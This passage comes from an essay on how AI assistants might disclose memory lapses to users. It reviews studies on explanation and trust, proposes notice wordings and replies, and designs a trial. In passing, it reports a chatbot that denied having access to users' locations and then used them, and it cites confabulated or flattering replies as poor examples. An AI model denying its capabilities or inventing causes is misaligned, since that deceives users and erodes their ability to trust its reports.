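Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is the most useful of these studies for deciding how much to tell people, because it varied the amount. It began with an anecdote about a large class whose students noticed that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The instructor promised a statistical correction, and the students calmed down. When the instructor then published the original and corrected marks side by side, the students were upset again.

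Kizilcec recreated this in an online course where learners marked one another's essays. Software combined the marks and adjusted them for harsh or lenient markers. Each of 103 learners received a final grade along with one of three randomly chosen amounts of information:

- Low (39 learners): one sentence giving the grade and stating that it came from their peers.
- Medium (34 learners): a paragraph on how the software had adjusted the grade for markers' bias and accuracy, and why.
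- High (30 learners): the same paragraph, plus the individual marks and how the software had adjusted them.

The learners then answered four questions about the marking, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a learner's expectations as violated if their grade was more than two points lower than the one they had given their own essay.

| Information | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Gap |
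|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

With little information, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did. The gap disappeared with the medium explanation and came back with the full figures. Kizilcec concludes that an interface should offer some transparency, "not too little and not too much".

The numbers support a more cautious reading. The gap shrank by 1.18 points between the low and medium conditions, but only 0.70 of that came from higher trust among the disappointed learners. The other 0.48 came from lower trust among learners who got roughly the grade they expected. Kizilcec found no significant effect of transparency on this second group, so its drop may be due to chance, in which case part of the narrowing would be too. One of the four questions asked how well learners understood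 the grading, so an explanation could raise the trust score merely by being informative. Kizilcec also acknowledges that the groups were small.

It is also unclear what went wrong in the high condition. The extra figures may have confused people, since they rated their understanding lower than the medium group did. Or the figures may have reminded them of their disappointing grade. If confusion was the problem, Ruth needs a short explanation in plain words. But if the reminder was the problem, even a clear list of every deleted message about her brother might upset her.

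People with ordinary results were largely indifferent to the explanation, and this finding is easier to apply. Kizilcec suggests that people whose expectations have been violated look harder at the available information for a justification. A user who has just lost something will read a sentence she would have skipped the day before, which is a good reason to put a short explanation next to the lapse. This is compatible with the advice from aviation to warn people early, since a warning can prevent the surprise and the later explanation reaches people who ignored the warning.

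### Blaming friends for an algorithm

Neither the students nor the online learners were asked whether they suspected a particular person. In another study, some Facebook users did suspect someone in particular. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015), whose title quotes one of them, studied 40 people who used Facebook's news feed. Software chose only some of their friends' posts to show, and 25 of the 40 did not know this.

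Those who didn't know still noticed that some friends' posts were missing, and they often concluded that these friends had decided to exclude them. This is the best real-world example of the fourth link in Ruth's chain. An undisclosed process removed something, and the user, who had no technical explanation, attributed it to another person's choice. The inference was reasonable, because people do sometimes hide posts from acquaintances, but it was hurtful, particularly when the missing posts came from close friends and family.

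The researchers then used a tool to show participants their filtered feed beside an unfiltered one, so they could see that a friend had been posting all along. Many of those who had not known about the software were at first surprised and angry. They no longer had reason to blame their friends, but they now knew that the company was choosing posts for them, which made it the obvious target for their anger.

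Most did not stay angry, and by the end of the study they were mostly satisfied with the feed. When Eslami and colleagues contacted them two to six months later, their satisfaction was generally about the same as before they knew. They also felt more in control and used the site more actively. The study can't show how much of this the explanation caused, because it had no comparison group of people who weren't told, and people who agree to a long session with researchers may be unusually patient. But it suggests that brief anger at the company doesn't mean the explanation has failed.

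A company might prefer its customers to blame the wrong person, at least in the short term. If Ruth suspects her sister of getting into the account, the company loses nothing. If she learns that the company's software lost its memory of Daniel, she may cancel her subscription. But Ruth and her sister are clearly better off if Ruth learns what happened.

### When the company denies it

In the opposite case, users notice something real and the company contradicts them. Kelley Cotter describes this in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*. Influencers believed Instagram was limiting the reach of their posts without telling them, a practice known as shadowbanning. When they complained, Instagram gave the response that Cotter uses as her title.

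Cotter interviewed influencers and collected public discussion of the dispute. She introduced the term "black box gaslighting" for when a platform uses its authority over its own software to make users doubt what they have learned about it. Users can't inspect the software, so they can't prove their case, and the company's denial makes them look gullible.

A denial like this may be accurate in a narrow sense. Instagram did hold some posts back from its recommendations, including posts that broke no rule, so whether it was "shadowbanning" users depended on the definition. But a user whose audience had suddenly shrunk wanted to know why. Snap's chatbot raised suspicion more directly by denying that it had access to locations and then using them.

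"Gaslighting" suggests a deliberate attempt to undermine people. Cotter's evidence is about how the dispute worked and how it felt to influencers, so it is stronger on the effect than on the motive. The effect matters here even if the motive was innocent. Someone who has seen a platform deny a thing they observed learns to distrust its later denials, which may be true. Telling Ruth "You never mentioned Daniel" would be worse than saying nothing, because she can see his name on the screen and would then have a reason to discount anything else the assistant says, including the real cause.

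Changing the story does similar damage, as it did for the forum user who got three incompatible explanations for one memory failure.

### An explanation that Ruth can test

The effect of the explanations discussed so far depends on whether the user believes their source. If an explanation makes a prediction that she can check, a distrustful user can sometimes test it without having to trust the source.

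Suppose a state notice tells Ruth that the conversation has exceeded the assistant's context window and that the assistant can see only the messages since Tuesday. She could ask about one detail from Monday and another from Wednesday. If the notice is true, the assistant should be able to recall only the detail from Wednesday. If the notice is a cover story for somebody deleting things about Daniel, there is no particular reason for the missing material to end at Tuesday.

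Bayes' theorem gives the effect of this test on the odds that someone is tampering:

new odds = old odds × P(pass | tampering) / P(pass | full window)

If the chance of passing is 90% when the window is full and 10% when someone is tampering (both figures are invented), a pass divides the odds of tampering by nine, and a failure multiplies them by nine. The first figure is below 100% because the assistant might overlook Wednesday's detail or recover Monday's from a stored note. In the earlier example, an explanation that seemed like a cover story left Ruth's suspicion at 50% and the more suspicious user's at 96%.

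| | Before the test | After one pass | After two independent passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| The more suspicious user | 96% | 74% | 24% | Over 99% |
| A user who thinks the plotters would fake a pass | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Ruth had to trust only her own test, not the company, to get from 50% to 10%. The second user needs more than one test, and the tests have to be separate. Asking about Monday three times in a row counts as one test.

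An explanation specific enough to check can turn out to be wrong, and the column for failures shows that a wrong explanation does far more harm than a vague one. If the notice names Tuesday when the cut fell on Thursday, Ruth's suspicion jumps to 90%. This is another reason to rely on the software's own records. If there are none, admitting that the cause is unknown is safer than making a confident guess.

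The last row describes someone whose suspicion an explanation can't lower. He thinks the people deceiving him can make any test come out right, so a pass is equally likely with or without a plot and doesn't change his suspicion. By the same reasoning, a failure shouldn't change it either. If he ignores every pass but counts every failure as proof, he has stopped letting evidence count against his belief, which is close to the psychiatric definition of a delusion. Someone applying Bayes' theorem to unusual starting beliefs would not do this.

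### Calmer but not better informed

An explanation can lower suspicion without making people's trust more accurate. The soldier-spotting studies suggested this, and a more recent experiment shows it clearly. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants, given each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also got an explanation of each score.

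Participants noticed the bad scores to some extent, and they trusted the system less when its output violated their expectations. Those who had an explanation stayed closer to wrong scores than those who had none, although the researchers had predicted that explanations would make the errors stand out. Explanations made little difference when the scores were right.

These explanations accompanied an error that the system had not acknowledged, whereas Ruth would get an explanation for a lapse she had already noticed. For her, the risk is more that a good explanation may make the assistant's next answer seem more credible. The result doesn't show that explaining the lapse would mislead her about the lapse itself.

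More information doesn't reliably fix this. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which 1,250 online participants used a model that predicted apartment prices. Participants saw either two or eight features of each apartment, and some also saw how much weight the model gave each feature. Those who saw more data were worse at noticing when an apartment's peculiarity made the model's price wrong. Drawing their attention to the peculiar feature helped. A message telling Ruth that the assistant can't see anything from before Tuesday would be similarly specific, unlike a general reminder that AI can make mistakes. Even the simulated users whom researchers warned about flattery were sometimes misled by it.

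Explanations also cannot make up for continued failure. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports a study in which participants watched soldiers work with a robot that occasionally misunderstood the situation. The robot always explained its actions, and in some trials it also shared the logic behind its decisions. Participants judged the robot by its reliability whether or not it shared that logic, and those who had seen it make one mistake continued to rate it as less reliable.

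This is a problem for anyone who hopes to repair trust with a well-written message, but it is reassuring in one respect, because the assistant has to earn trust by being reliable. The aim in Ruth's case should be for her to stop suspecting an intruder but keep doubting the assistant's memory, which has just failed. A company that measured only whether she felt better could easily count the loss of both doubts as a success.

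### When the belief is fixed

These studies all tested people who could change their minds. People with persecutory delusions have great difficulty doing so, and the clinicians who treat them rarely begin by presenting the facts.

The psychosis researcher Hamilton Morrin explained why in a Guardian interview excerpted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* (2026). If you immediately tell people with delusions that they are completely wrong, he said, most likely "they'll withdraw from you and become more socially isolated". He recommends trying to understand where the belief comes from without encouraging it, and he doubts that a chatbot can do both. This is a clinician's judgement, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with Zimbardo's story of the deaf man and his friends' honest denials.

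The treatments with the best evidence also avoid arguing directly against the delusion. In *Effects of cognitive behaviour therapy for worry on persecutory delusions in patients with psychosis*, Freeman and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 150 patients with lasting persecutory delusions to usual care, either alone or with six sessions of therapy. The therapists taught patients to spend less time worrying about their delusions, without addressing whether the delusions were true. Patients who received the therapy worried less, and their delusion scores fell by about two points more than with usual care alone on a 24-point scale, or roughly half a standard deviation. Freeman and colleagues estimated that the reduction in worry accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in delusions.

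The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the benefit could have come from having a sympathetic person to talk to. The same group of researchers addressed this in a later trial of the Feeling Safe programme (Freeman and colleagues, 2021), in which 130 patients received either six months of a new cognitive therapy or the same amount of befriending, which is friendly conversation about neutral subjects. In the therapy, patients worked on what kept their fear going, such as worry, poor sleep and low confidence, then returned to situations they had been avoiding to find out whether they were safe. On a scale from 0 to 100, their conviction in the delusion fell by about 11 points more than that of the befriended patients.

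Both are good results for a condition that often resists drugs. Still, if months of skilled therapy reduce conviction by 11 points more than friendly company does, a two-line message about context windows will not dislodge a delusion. In the most active part of the therapy, patients learned that they were safe by going out and testing it, rather than by hearing an explanation. This is a far more demanding version of Ruth's questions about Monday and Wednesday.

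Prediction error theories suggest one reason why treating worry might work. Someone who spends hours a day going over possible threats keeps expecting conditions to change for the worse, which resembles a high volatility prior. If that is right, successful therapy should lower the prior, and patients should switch less often after a win in the card game. They might also be less likely to read the next software update as a sign that everything had changed. Explaining a single memory lapse accounts for that one surprise but doesn't change how strongly the person expects another.

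When someone's belief is already fixed, a true explanation can help only modestly. It can avoid giving the delusion new material, which an invented cause, a false denial or an agreeable "yes, someone may have deleted him" would all do. It can also be worded to avoid an argument. A frightened man can accept "This conversation is now too long for me to see all of it" without first giving up his belief, because the statement is about the software. "Nobody is interfering with your account" contradicts him directly, and the assistant usually can't know whether it is true.

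Even the first sentence may fail, because he may take a truthful notice as part of the plot. Repeating it will probably make him warier. By then the missing name matters less than his fear, his lack of sleep and whether he has anyone to talk to, and he needs help with those from people who can be with him in person.

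## What should an assistant say when its memory fails, and how could that be tested?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all begun to show users some of what their assistants remember. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes a January 2026 release note in which OpenAI promised subscribers that any past chat ChatGPT used to answer a question would appear as a source. In May OpenAI introduced Memory Sources, which also covers saved notes, and in June it gave users a summary of what ChatGPT has learned about them that they can read and correct.

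Both views are incomplete. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* reports that only some of the chats the model searches appear as sources, though OpenAI plans to make the list more complete. The summary can omit details that are less relevant or, in OpenAI's words, "unsuitable for the summary".

A bigger problem for Ruth is that a list of what the assistant used can't show what it lost. When the assistant asks who Daniel is, its reply draws on no memory of him, so there is nothing to list. The list would be blank whether truncation had removed her explanation, a search had failed or somebody had switched memory off. In *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, on OpenAI's forum, chiemi_baba asked whether uneven recall was intended or a temporary fault. The person who replied could offer only their own reading of a help page.

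Google's Gemini has the same gap. It puts a "Previous chats" label under replies that drew on them, but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is occasionally wrong. Users can also ask Gemini whether it used past chats, as 9to5Google (2026) suggests, but the answer is a self-report and has the weaknesses already described.

### Notices about loss

Notices about loss are rarer and less consistent. According to limitededitionjonathan's *Ultimate Guide*, users see the message "Compacting our conversation so we can keep chatting" when Claude compacts a conversation, with an estimate of a minute or two. The notice doesn't identify the affected messages or show the summary that replaces them.

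Some specialised tools give more informative notices, which are evidently not hard to build. Amazon's programming assistant suggests compaction when its context window is about 80% full, and it displays the summary when a user runs the compaction command, according to AWS's *Chat history compaction in Amazon Q Developer*. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes an overlay in the college's chat service that marks the compacted messages.

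For truncation, Google publishes the size of Gemini's context window for each plan, starting at 32,000 tokens without a subscription. Yet Android Authority reported that the Gemini chatbot began to lose earlier parts of a conversation well before the advertised million tokens, and said Google could be "far more transparent" about this gap. Character.AI comes closer to the early warning that aviation researchers recommend. According to Blockchain News, it shows users what is filling a character's memory and alerts them as space runs low.

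Without an explanation, users are left to guess. RoboRhythms' blog post *Why Character AI's Memory Feels Broken Lately* describes a spell of poor memory that Character AI had not explained. Some users suggested that the company was weakening the free version on purpose to sell subscriptions. Their complaint was about a business, like most of those on OpenAI's forum.

Replika shows users some memories in a tab, while a "deeper system" draws on patterns across all their conversations. The company warns that deleting memories may affect what the companion can recall. Its explanation of memory doesn't cover dropped messages or changes of model, even though a change in behaviour caused the app's worst crisis.

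The rules on deletion vary between companies, and Anthropic has reversed its own. Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory. Under the new one, the memories remain until the user deletes them separately, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Someone who learned the old rule could reasonably feel deceived when Claude brings up a subject from a deleted conversation.

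The same page contains a rare example of a company anticipating memory loss. When Anthropic moved users to the new system, it told anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something to export the old memory and paste the missing part back in. Unfortunately, users had to look for this advice themselves. The export option was available until 9 September 2026.

Anthropic also shows a notice the first time Claude declines to save something because it involves a sensitive topic such as health. If Ruth used Claude and dismissed that notice on her first evening, she might not connect it with a lapse five weeks later. Turning on the setting for saving sensitive topics at that point would not recover what she had already said about Daniel, because it applies only from then on.

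Anthropic handles one kind of model change better than any of these memory failures. When a safety check moves a conversation from a Fable model to an Opus model, a notice explains the switch and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* gives more general advice. It acknowledges that a change can feel disruptive and directs distressed users to crisis support, but it only helps people who already know that the model has changed.

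### A notice for each event

A state notice should appear near the lapse, describe one event and give the user some way to check it. The table proposes a notice for each cause of forgetting described earlier. The software should issue these from its own records, except for the notice about a failed search, which the model can write because it can see the search results.

| Event | Trigger | Wording | Where Ruth can check |
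|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The window is nearly full | "This chat is getting long. Soon the assistant won't see the oldest messages." | A line across the chat, which moves down as messages drop out |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | "The assistant now has a summary of the messages above. Some details may be missing." | A link to the summary |
| New or temporary chat | A chat opens without stored memories | "This chat starts without your stored memories." | The memory setting |
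| Failed retrieval | A search for something she mentioned finds nothing | "I searched your past chats for Daniel and found nothing. The search can miss things." | Her own search of past chats |
| Revised or stale memory | The system rewrites a stored note | "Your memory summary changed on 3 May." | The old and new versions, side by side |
| Disabled memory | A memory setting changes | "Memory has been off since 3 May. The change came from a phone signed in to this account." | A dated list of changes to settings |
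| Incomplete deletion | She deletes a chat but its memories remain | "You deleted this chat. Two memories from it remain." | The two memories, each with a delete button |
| Change of model | A different model writes the reply | "Another model wrote this reply because you reached your weekly limit." | A label on every reply |

The wording for disabled memory avoids "You turned memory off" because the software can identify the account and device used to make the change, but not the person who made it. If an administrator or parent made the change, the notice should name that role.

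### What the assistant should reply

Users will still ask the assistant directly about memory failures. No study appears to have tested replies to these questions, so the examples below draw by analogy on the evidence about explanations.

First, suppose truncation has removed the message in which Ruth explained who Daniel is. A poor reply would be "Of course, Daniel! How is he feeling today?" A model can write that from her latest message alone, with no idea that he is her brother. Ruth would be relieved until it asked, two messages later, whether he was her son. A better reply would be:

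> "I can only see this chat from Tuesday evening onward, and I can't find anything there about who Daniel is. You may well have told me earlier. Could you remind me?"

The software has to supply "Tuesday evening". If it doesn't, the model should say only that it may not have the whole conversation. The second sentence is meant to keep Ruth from starting to doubt her own memory.

Now suppose she asks whether somebody deleted Daniel. "No, nobody has touched your memory" and "Yes, it looks as though someone removed him" are equally poor, because the model has no evidence for either. It could instead write:

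> "I don't know. I can't see who has changed your notes or settings. The notes I have don't mention Daniel, but the system may never have saved anything about him. You can check under Settings, then Memory. If you find a change you didn't make, I'd suggest changing your password and contacting support."

Support staff may not be able to answer either. Anthropic logs when the owner of a company account turns memory on or off for the whole organisation, but not when individual members edit their memories. OpenAI offers a version history of saved memories on some plans. An assistant can't answer Ruth's question well unless the company that provides it has kept a record of changes to its memory.

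The hardest case is a man who already believes that the company is watching him. "You're right to be careful, they may be monitoring you" would feed the belief. "Nobody is watching you" would contradict him, and for many products it would be untrue. People review a subset of Gemini chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which adds that Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Turning off the setting that saves activity stops review for product improvement, but reviewers may still see chats for safety reasons. If he asks Gemini whether anyone is reading his messages, it could reply:

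> "Google has people review some chats to improve the service and keep it safe. I can't see whether anyone has read yours. Feeling watched can be very frightening. How have you been sleeping? Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight?"

In this reply, the assistant states the general practice once, admits what it can't see, and then turns to how he is doing. It takes no position on whether anybody is singling him out. If he brings the subject up again, the assistant shouldn't spend an hour going through privacy settings with him, since that would probably give him more to worry about.

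If he mentions harming himself or someone else, plans to confront the people he thinks are watching, or hasn't slept for days, the assistant should direct him to human help before addressing the question about reviewers. It should suggest emergency services if the danger is immediate, and otherwise a crisis line, his doctor or a person nearby.

### What disclosure costs

Notices interrupt the user, so an assistant should give one warning rather than one for every lost message, and a moving line can then mark where its memory begins. Some memory systems lose things too gradually for notices to be practical. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes Ombre Brain, a memory system for companion agents in which memories fade into an archive unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, and notes that a scoring formula therefore determines what the agent remembers. A user could reasonably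 want to see that archive, but probably wouldn't want a message each time a trivial remark is archived.

They can also cause alarm. Anthropic's safety checks examine everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web pages, so text that the user never typed can trigger a change of model. The relevant setting is labelled "Switch models when a message is flagged". A frightened person who learns that the system has flagged something he didn't write may assume the worst. It would help to tell him that the check is automatic and, if the software can identify a web page as the cause, to say so.

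Precise notices are easier to test but easier to get wrong. Snowflake's *Context management* describes a gauge that shows how full the context window is. Its breakdown of what fills the window is an estimate, and the software caps the gauge at 100% so it never shows an impossible figure. This is sensible for programmers, who can read the note explaining it. For Ruth, a plain "nearly full" would be safer than "93%", because she could mistake a sudden jump in an estimate for interference.

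Privacy is a harder problem, because a record that can prove a deletion must keep some trace of what the user deleted. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. A dated entry reading "one memory deleted from this phone" would answer most of Ruth's question without repeating anything about her brother's illness. Even that entry could reveal the deletion to a controlling partner who shares the account, so users should be able to clear the list. The notices should leave out names and diagnoses, since other people may see the screen. OpenAI already omits Memory Sources from chats that users share by link.

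Some people will make the notices part of a delusion. Someone who sees personal messages in unrelated events may find one in "Some details may be missing". Designers can't prevent this, but they can use the same dull wording for everyone and publish it. A relative or doctor could then look up the sentence and see that many other people had received it.

### A trial with four groups

A fairly ordinary trial could test whether these notices lower suspicion. Healthy adults would spend ten minutes on each of five evenings using an assistant to plan something harmless, such as a party for a friend. The assistant would work well for the first four evenings. On the fifth, the software would replace the earlier conversations with a summary. For half the participants, chosen at random, the summary would leave out the friend, so the assistant would ask who she was. Half of each group would also see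 the compaction notice from the table above.

| | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Summary keeps the friend | A | B |
| Summary leaves her out | C | D |

Compaction happens in all four groups, so the notice is true even in group B, where the assistant forgets nothing important. The four good evenings matter too, because Danisan's interviews suggest that people who expect a chatbot to forget are barely surprised when it does.

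The order of the questions matters because asking about sabotage can suggest the idea to people, as may have happened in the card game. Participants would first say, in their own words, whether anything had surprised them and what they thought had caused it. They would then fill in a questionnaire on state paranoia, meaning suspicion at that moment rather than a lasting tendency. It might ask whether they felt that anyone had tried to upset them in the past hour. Raters who didn't know which group each participant was in would sort the explanations into technical faults, business motives, the participant's own mistakes and deliberate acts against the participant.

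The last measure is how well participants understand what happened. A multiple-choice test could take realistic wrong answers from *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study in which some people thought an assistant's memory was part of its training data and others believed that nothing carried over between chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) likewise notes that most users assume sensitive disclosures stay within one session. A harder test would list eight details from earlier evenings, ask participants which ones the assistant could still recall, and then let them check. If a notice made participants less suspicious but no better at these predictions, it would have calmed them without helping them understand the assistant's memory.

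### How many people?

By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare the averages of two groups, each needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations and the numbers in brackets come from the 5% and the 80%. For a difference of 0.3, which is fairly small, n is 175.

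But the main question is whether the notice reduces the effect of forgetting, and that is an interaction, a difference between two differences:

(C − A) − (D − B)

All four averages contribute random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 requires 349 people per group, or 1,396 in total. If 15% drop out or answer carelessly, researchers must recruit 411 per group.

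Even this may be optimistic. Suppose forgetting raises paranoia by 0.3 standard deviations and the notice removes half of that increase. The interaction is then only 0.15, and the trial needs about 1,400 people per group. It would be more practical to compare only C and D, to test whether people who have just had a memory failure are less suspicious if they see a notice. With 349 people in each group, this comparison could detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. However, most healthy people will score near the bottom of a paranoia scale, which makes any average difference hard to see. The share who blame a deliberate act may be more revealing. With the same two groups, the trial could detect a fall in that share from 10% to about 4.5%.

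The trial could not measure how often forgetting leads to delusion. If it happened to one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among the 698 people in groups C and D would be about 7%. In any case, the researchers should try to prevent it from happening to anyone.

### Protecting the participants

For that reason, researchers should exclude anyone who is under 18, has a history of psychosis or mania, is in crisis, depends heavily on a chatbot for company, or scores high on a paranoia questionnaire a week beforehand. They would then learn little about the users who worry clinicians most. A safer study for those users would not stage a failure. Patients in treatment could read draft notices with their clinician, say how they would have understood them when they were unwell, and help rewrite them.

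Consent is difficult because a form that warns of arranged memory failures gives every participant an innocent explanation for them, which could eliminate the effect. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants that the assistant may make mistakes and that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Participants should be able to leave at any time and still get the full explanation, and an ethics committee should set a level of distress at which the trial stops.

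Anyone in group C who suspected that a person had removed the friend on purpose will have been right, because the researchers did it. In the debriefing, the researchers should say so plainly, show the participant the summary that the model received, explain that a computer assigned the groups at random, and put the friend's name back while the participant watches. They should then repeat the paranoia questionnaire, once right away and once a week later, with a clinician ready to call anyone whose score has not come back down.

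Companies wouldn't need to stage failures, because their assistants already forget. A company could randomly choose which users with truncated conversations see a notice. To detect whether notices halved a rate of one delusion per 10,000 users, it would need about 471,000 users in each group, assuming it identified delusions perfectly. With the imperfect detector imagined earlier, it would need about 4.4 million per group. ChatGPT has enough users for that. But OpenAI would have to search millions of people's messages for signs of psychosis, including messages from people who fear that the company is watching them, so it should ask for their consent first.
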